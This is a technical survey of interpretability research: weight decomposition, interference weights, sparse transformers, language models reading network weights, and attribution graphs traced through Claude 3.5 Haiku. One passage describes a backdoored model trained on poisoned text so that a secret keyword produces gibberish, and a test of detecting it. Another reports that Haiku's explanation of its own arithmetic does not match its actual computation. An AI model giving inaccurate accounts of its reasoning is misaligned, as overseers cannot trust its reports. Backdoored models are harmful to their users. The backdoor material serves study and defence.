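A third mechanism is more selective and sits mainly in one head. Its query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its key pieces respond to "it" and "there", so it detects phrases like "there is". The detector is crude, and a verb late in a passage will often attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An accurate account of the weights should include flaws like this one, which a tidier explanation would have missed.

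### Princesses and brackets

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this one prediction, even when an adversarial search chose what happened to the rest, and found a set of 150.

The two strongest routes through the pieces are easy to follow. On the first, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and the last attention layer carries information about gender from that word to "lost". Removing one output piece from that attention layer changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second route begins at "lost" and passes through the third MLP layer, where pieces that respond to verbs raise the probability of a pronoun. The pieces are not perfectly specific, though. One on the gender route responds to female names and text about women, but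 also to scientific writing.

When the only requirement was that the prediction survive with all other pieces switched off, six pieces were enough. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also worked on "The lady lost", so they would have passed a simple check on a new sentence. But when an adversarial search set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't include whatever keeps the model from predicting something else.

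Bushnaq and colleagues think that much published work on circuits has this problem, since it usually tests a circuit with everything else removed in one fixed way. Their own standard is arguably too severe, because the unmodified model never runs with its pieces at such contrived strengths. The 150-piece circuit doesn't fully meet that standard either. It assigns "her" a probability of 1.000 with everything else off, but 0.443 under the adversarial search.

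For "The prince lost", the researchers found a similar set of 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. They also found a six-piece version that produces "his", even when given the princess sentence. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something marks the subject as female.

The second case is the mathematical expression "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" with a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 pieces, and information about the opening bracket reaches the final position in stages. The second layer's attention brings some of it forward, which helps trigger a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets and similar marks. When the researchers removed that layer's attention output pieces, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing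 bracket, but it had lost the information about which bracket was open. Removing two later MLP pieces had a similar effect, reducing the probability of ">" to 0.046.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece connects a particular input to a particular output, changing its write vector should change the model's behavior predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o", to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

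The edit worked, but the researchers got better results by training a small add-on to the same matrix on 947 examples, using a standard technique called LoRA. The add-on changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit, both in the surrounding text and elsewhere. When trained on only ten examples, it had fewer side effects in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. Manual editing may therefore be useful when examples are scarce. The researchers say they chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

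### Decomposing only part of a model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power, even at this size. Vigouroux and Sharkey published a targeted version in July 2026 that searches only for the parts a model uses on a chosen set of texts.

Running VPD on those texts alone would not work well, because a narrow set of texts produces activations in only a few directions and leaves the pieces unconstrained in the others. The targeted method therefore also trains on ordinary text, and lets the remainder Δ hold every mechanism that the chosen texts don't use. Δ stays fully on for ordinary text, but an adversarial search can remove it on the chosen texts, so the pieces have to reproduce the model's output there without it.

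The researchers applied this to the same four-layer model, with web-styling code (CSS) as the target. It took about 7 percent as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6 nats, but diverged by at least 2 nats on every other language tested. Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

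The method's most convincing test used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 pieces of the weights for these two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. A decomposition trained only on the two lines produced pieces that reproduced them just as well, but removing those pieces disrupted predictions on unrelated text.

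Vigouroux and Sharkey then rewired the model. They took a piece that responds to the numpy line and one that responds to the pandas line, and exchanged their write vectors:

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ became u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ,

with some rescaling. After they did this to two pairs of pieces, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. They had picked these two pairs in advance and tried no others. Nothing in the training rewarded pieces for being exchangeable, so this is better evidence than a good reconstruction score.

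However, short memorised phrases are about the easiest thing to edit, and the method can overlook backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the pieces because keeping one working copy was enough to reproduce the output. They saw signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. Anyone using the method to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could remove one copy and leave another in place.

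### Tying pieces to features

Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, connects the two kinds of analysis directly. It learns a dictionary of activation features and a set of weight pieces together, with exactly one piece for each feature. When a feature is active its piece is on, and otherwise the piece is off. With gₖ as this switch, the estimated output of the matrix is

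ŷ = Σ gₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ.

Training minimises the error in the matrix's own output, |y − ŷ|², plus the error in rebuilding the activations from the features. VPD's training loss instead depends mainly on the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on a single matrix from each of three models, with about 32 active pieces per token. In one test, a language model had to pick the passage that didn't belong with a piece's other examples. Random guessing would score 0.20. In another, they deleted the pieces with the greatest effect on a chosen activation feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. The table shows that share as a multiple of the share for random pieces.

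| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing one feature | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does no better than chance on the two larger models. This may be partly because Cao and colleagues used the same penalties for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tuning them for each one. But a version that adjusted the main penalty automatically did no better, and ignoring low importances helped only on GPT-2. Nobody has yet shown that VPD works on a model with billions of parameters.

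The editing scores also look better than they are. Even in Qwen, where ASPD did best, only about 5 percent of the total change fell on the chosen feature, and the rest was spread over thousands of others. The transcoder, adapted to a single matrix, matches or beats ASPD in several comparisons, so it is hard to say how much tying pieces of the weights to features helps.

ASPD gets its results partly by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix or be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because adding them to the transcoder mostly made it worse, though they still think removability could be valuable. Without these requirements, there is less reason to believe that a piece is part of the model's weights rather than just a good way to predict the matrix's output.

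The strongest evidence that ASPD's pieces correspond to something real comes from GPT-2 small, the only model Cao and colleagues decomposed completely. They split its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces and looked for the indirect object circuit. One attention head in this circuit makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Subtracting one query piece and one key piece from its weights removed most of the head's own attention to that name. The pieces were sometimes less specific than the known mechanism. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, but the circuit depends on which name it was.

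### Are these the network's own parts?

Parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms of toy models. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested it on a model with 100 input features and a separate mechanism for each. When they targeted three of the features, the method found exactly three mechanisms, which stayed inactive for the other inputs.

Language models have no known correct decomposition to check against, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared decompositions trained from different seeds, matching each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. Read vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 and write vectors 0.48, compared with 0.13 before training. Ordinary transcoders agreed much better, at 0.81. One argument that VPD doesn't split features is that only 2.7 percent of its pieces had two or more close matches in a larger decomposition, compared with 57 percent for transcoders.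 The low agreement between seeds weakens this argument, because pieces that often have no close match will rarely have two, even if VPD does split features.

Some disagreement over how to split a matrix is harmless. For example, a matrix that copies (x, y) unchanged can be split along the axes, the diagonals, or any other pair of perpendicular directions. If the network always uses both dimensions together, these splits are equally good, so the individual pieces are arbitrary even though the two-dimensional mechanism is real. Grouping pieces that the model uses at the same time should remove this kind of disagreement. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried this, without carefully tuning the grouping, the groups had an average similarity of only 0.32, little better than the 0.28 for single pieces.

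They doubt that there must be one correct decomposition. Networks may learn easily because many different settings of the weights work well, and there could also be many equally faithful ways to divide the weights. So far, the evidence fits that view better than it fits a fixed list of parts. Different runs produce different decompositions, long adversarial searches break the decomposition, and the selected pieces recover at most 27 percent of the training compute.

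Still, some claims about the pieces don't depend on how the weights were divided. For example, a small change to particular weights makes the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" while leaving other text nearly unchanged. Anyone can check this by running the edited model, and it would remain true even if another decomposition divided those weights differently. But the claim that a particular piece is *the* numpy mechanism depends on one run of one method.

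## Which single connections matter

Parameter decomposition learns a new set of parts, which differs between runs. A researcher can instead use existing units, such as tokens and features, and calculate how strongly each directly affects the others. If most of these connections were close to zero and the rest made sense, a person could read a network much like a program, without running it on any input.

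### Virtual weights and interference

The direct linear effect of one unit on another is called a virtual weight. Suppose one unit adds the vector d to the residual stream, and a later unit takes the dot product of the stream with its own vector e. Then

virtual weight = e · d.

Multiplying a model's first and last matrices gives a table of next-token scores. Each score is a virtual weight from an input token to an output token.

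In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic calculated all the virtual weights in a one-layer transformer. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the table of these weights has 16.8 million entries. The residual stream is 256 numbers wide, so the two matrices that produce the table contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each entry separately. Adjusting a token's vector to correct one entry changes thousands of others, and some of these side effects remain in the trained model.

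Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and exist only because so many connections share so few dimensions, are called interference weights. The earlier example of three features in two dimensions has six of them. If the network's job is to copy each feature to its own output, the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 elsewhere. The actual weights are the dot products of the three directions:

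| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Feature 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Feature 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

In one toy model, the interference weights are easy to recognise because they are smaller than the real weights and have the opposite sign. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that real and interference weights overlapped in size. In a simpler model, they compared two networks trained from different seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

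### A strong connection that only does harm

The one-layer model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on predictions there makes them worse.

A weight like this can remain after training because other parts of the model cancel most of its effect. The table illustrates this with invented scores for only three possible continuations.

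| Continuation | Score from the "IN" weight | Score from everything else | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 73.1% |
| "T" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 26.9% |
| "utions" | 5 | −6 | −1 | 0.07% |

Turner and colleagues use two measures to separate weights like these. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. If a is the list of amounts a weight adds to the output scores, and p is the list of output probabilities, then

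effectiveness = ½ × the average over the text of Varₚ(a),

where Varₚ is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. This approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. In the example, it is 0.89 for the weight to "E" but only 0.008 for the larger weight to "utions".

A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. When the right answer is "E", removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by 1.8 nats, while removing the weight to "utions" lowers it by 0.0007 nats.

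In the real model, the "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations that make sense after "IN".

Weight size is sometimes a good guide to which connections matter. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, and its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting its weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

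Even when nothing is wrong with the weights, a reader who looks only at the largest positive ones can misunderstand how a feature works. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which seem unrelated to line breaks, and a second route through attention nearly cancels them. Attention sends a similar signal to line breaks and to other whitespace, and the feature singles out line breaks because strong negative weights stop it from responding to the other whitespace.

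### Tens of millions of connections

To describe the whole model this way, Turner and colleagues replaced its MLP layer with a 4,096-feature transcoder and a term for the transcoder's errors. They calculated the weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through each of the four attention heads. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights, because every pair of units had its own weight.

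They removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights removed | Number left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights therefore do very little. But even the last of these cuts leaves 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1 percent of them, which is roughly the original number of parameters, does serious damage.

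A better way of choosing weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because measurement noise around zero would also make about half the values positive. But when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful.

About 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6 percent, or 45 million, account for 99 percent. These totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would also take a great deal of computation, even in a model this small.

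Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning that too many connections between these units matter to call it sparse. The same computation could be sparse in a different set of units. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each raise the scores of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Connecting every pair directly takes a million weights, but adding one unit in between that represents "a word has just ended" reduces that to 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too, so a better set of units may exist, though nobody has found one that makes this model sparse.

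Discarding interference weights may also be unsafe. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a connection that rarely matters there could still matter on an input designed to exploit it. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights for many purposes, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

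### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can also avoid the problem by training a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

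They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They fixed every other unit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

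The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

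Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. But the average falls as the list gets longer. A nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.1 over 20, the same as a flat list with one open bracket over ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers tested it on the whole model with nothing removed.

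The bracket circuit is less isolated than the first one. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers also chose these circuits for close study because the circuits looked simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this method ever to produce a frontier model.

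A sparse model could still help explain a dense one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model was then much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

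A small circuit may not be the one the model relies on. Drori repeated the sparse training in 2026 and, according to Turner and colleagues, found that the circuits can be small and interpretable but unfaithful to the model's computation. The six weight pieces that were enough to produce "her" in the princess example had the same weakness. Gao and colleagues found that deleting their circuits badly damaged performance, so the model needs those parts, but they accept that full confidence would require stricter tests.

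### Describing one weight at a time

Each of these circuits explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for descriptions of single weights that hold across all the text a model was trained on. It studies nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four models: one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense Pythia-70m.

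The researchers set each weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a description, the researchers kept the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They then repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the description did not apply.

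Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which undoes 90 percent of the increase. Keeping it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.008, which undoes 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The second condition was needed because a description that applied everywhere would undo the whole increase without explaining anything.

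| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, but the last column is the most demanding test and shows the clearest difference between sparse and dense models. The percentages differ by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same with all four writers tested.

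Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as interpretable, because those weights do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. This makes the result sound stronger than it is. If 99 percent of a model's weights are zero and 15 percent of the others have a reliable description, more than 99 percent of all weights count as explained, but 85 percent of the weights that can affect the output have no reliable description.

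Some of the failures may come from the form of the descriptions. The Python functions can test for particular nearby words but can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight.

Descriptions of single weights can also show details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech. Some of its incoming weights respond to words such as "said" and "whispered" and raise its activation, while others respond to "thought" and "believed" and lower it. However, the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

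### Giving the weights to a language model

Even a small network has too many weights for a person to inspect one by one. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues of MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could inspect a network's weights. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, with no tools, it identified the game as Breakout. They also reported that Astra edited a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) points out that Astra wrote Python programs for that experiment and did not work from the raw numbers alone.

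Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading test in a three-day study, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights. But most of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board and a labelled type of object. If a type of object never appears on a square, training leaves the corresponding weights close to their small starting values, and a person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap of weight sizes.

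Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. On a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but wrongly concluded that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. Astra usually worked out where things were, but not what the actions did. But in one attempt at another game, it correctly inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because the player never left the middle row.

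Reading worked much better on networks that Astra had written itself. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its Breakout network were nonzero, whereas the trained Breakout network used nearly all of its weights. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated Astra's network back into a Python program without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. This shows that a language model can read a network as a program when someone has written it as one.

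In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as text. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs. Opus still found which outputs formed the vehicle group, but it labelled them in the usual class order, so it mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

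Another network classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy. Opus 5.5 described the network's training data as animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog". It was good at local calculations, such as working out that a barely trained network had received about three updates, but by its own account it had not followed signals through the middle layers in detail. Most of these tests were run only once. The model also had no calculator, so the results don't show what it could do with tools.

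The Turing researchers also tried a task closer to a safety audit. They gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which they had trained on poisoned text so that a secret keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added only at the end. Guessing would get at least seven right about 17 percent of the time. Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it pointed to unusual values for rarely used tokens, which probably came from the gibberish itself. In the second, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

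## Tracing one answer through a production model

Tracing how a model produces a single answer is easier than reading all its weights, because only a small fraction of its features are active on any one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. It uses attribution graphs, which map how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it, largely on a smaller, 18-layer model.

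### How to build an attribution graph

The method rewrites the model in terms of features, then traces the answer back through them:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but it can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token.
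2. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
3. Freeze the attention patterns. This means recording how strongly each head attended to each token on this prompt and treating those numbers as constants. The researchers do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale the stream. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.
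4. Calculate each contribution as a × w, where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the combined weight of all direct routes from it to the later one.
5. Prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing about nine tenths of the nodes typically reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20 percent. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.
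6. Change the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In the first step, the strength of a feature depends on the residual stream x at its own layer:

a = JumpReLU(e · x),

where e is a learned vector, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the output of MLP layer m is the sum of a × dₘ over all features from that layer or earlier, where dₘ is the vector a feature writes at layer m. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances the error of these estimates against a penalty on active features.

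After the second step, the rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is true by construction, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

Some invented numbers show how the tracing works. Suppose Haiku is about to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

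| Feature | Where its input comes from | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | the token "Dallas" | 6 |
| | error term | 1 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" | 3.5 |
| | "say a capital" | 3 |
| | the token "Dallas", directly | 1 |
| | error term | 0.5 |

"Dallas" directly supplies 1 of the 8 units that activate "say Austin", or 12.5 percent. It also supplies six sevenths of the input to "Texas", which supplies 3.5 of the 8 units, so the route through "Texas" adds 37.5 percent. If "say a capital" gets all its input from the word "capital", that word accounts for another 37.5 percent, and the remaining 12.5 percent comes from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that traces back to the prompt, here 87.5 percent, the replacement score, and use it to measure how complete a graph is. In one sample graph from the 18-layer model, the score was 61 percent, compared with 37 percent using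 ordinary transcoders.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to the Austin features.

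To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

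They then replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. To find the features that represented California, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

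This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state. In the other experiments, the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital", which makes it less likely that California features simply promote "Sacramento" by association, without any step that looks up a capital. However, to inhibit a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, a value it never has in ordinary use. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about whether the Texas step matters than about how much it contributes to the answer compared with the shortcut.

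### Planning a rhyme

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit" instead. The features also influenced the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers varied the position of the edit in one poem, and the edit had an effect only at the line break.

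They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words Haiku plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used similar graphs to look for planning in other models and concluded that the ability emerges in larger ones. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the study required a feature to predict the word before the model writes it and to affect whether the model writes it.

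### How Haiku adds, and how it says it adds

To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku uses several routes in parallel. In one, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to the result that the sum ends in 5. Another estimates the sum at roughly 92. Neither is enough alone, but if the estimate limits the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

Inhibiting the "ends in 6" feature disrupted the last digit but not the estimate, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

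When asked how it got 95, Haiku's explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same parallel routes as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Its description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it did, even for a simple sum.

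The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This result is more convincing than another correct sum would be, because the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

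### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is informal and depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. The published cases come from the successes, and the researchers say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

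A stricter test is to run the transcoder version without error terms. In the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent probability, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. But the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 11.5 percent in that model and 21.7 percent in Haiku, the production model, which suggests that Haiku's graphs are missing more.

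An error term has no label and no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one experiment, the prompt used scrambled capital letters to ask for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

A graph also shows only active features, but the model's behavior may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why those features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but there is no general way to pick out the relevant features from millions of inactive ones.

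Finally, each graph describes one prompt, and it is hard to tell how widely its mechanism applies to others. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three languages, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. They also wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand hides this variety, because a box labelled "say during" could contain different features on every prompt.

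### Tracing through attention

Freezing the attention patterns removes some of the most important computation from the graph. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to that option, but not why it attended to that option instead of the others.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap in July 2025. They split each attention score into a sum over pairs, much as VPD does, but used pairs of features instead of pieces of the weights:

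score = Σ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢ · Mgⱼ),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of features fᵢ and gⱼ at the current and earlier tokens, and M combines the head's query and key weights. The formula omits the terms for biases and errors. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, to find out which heads they needed to explain.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They always did this to some extent, but more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to a wrong option.

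The method also explains why Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier head marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and at the second "Aunt", later heads attend to a name with that mark. When the researchers prevented the later heads from matching on the mark, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few are changed.

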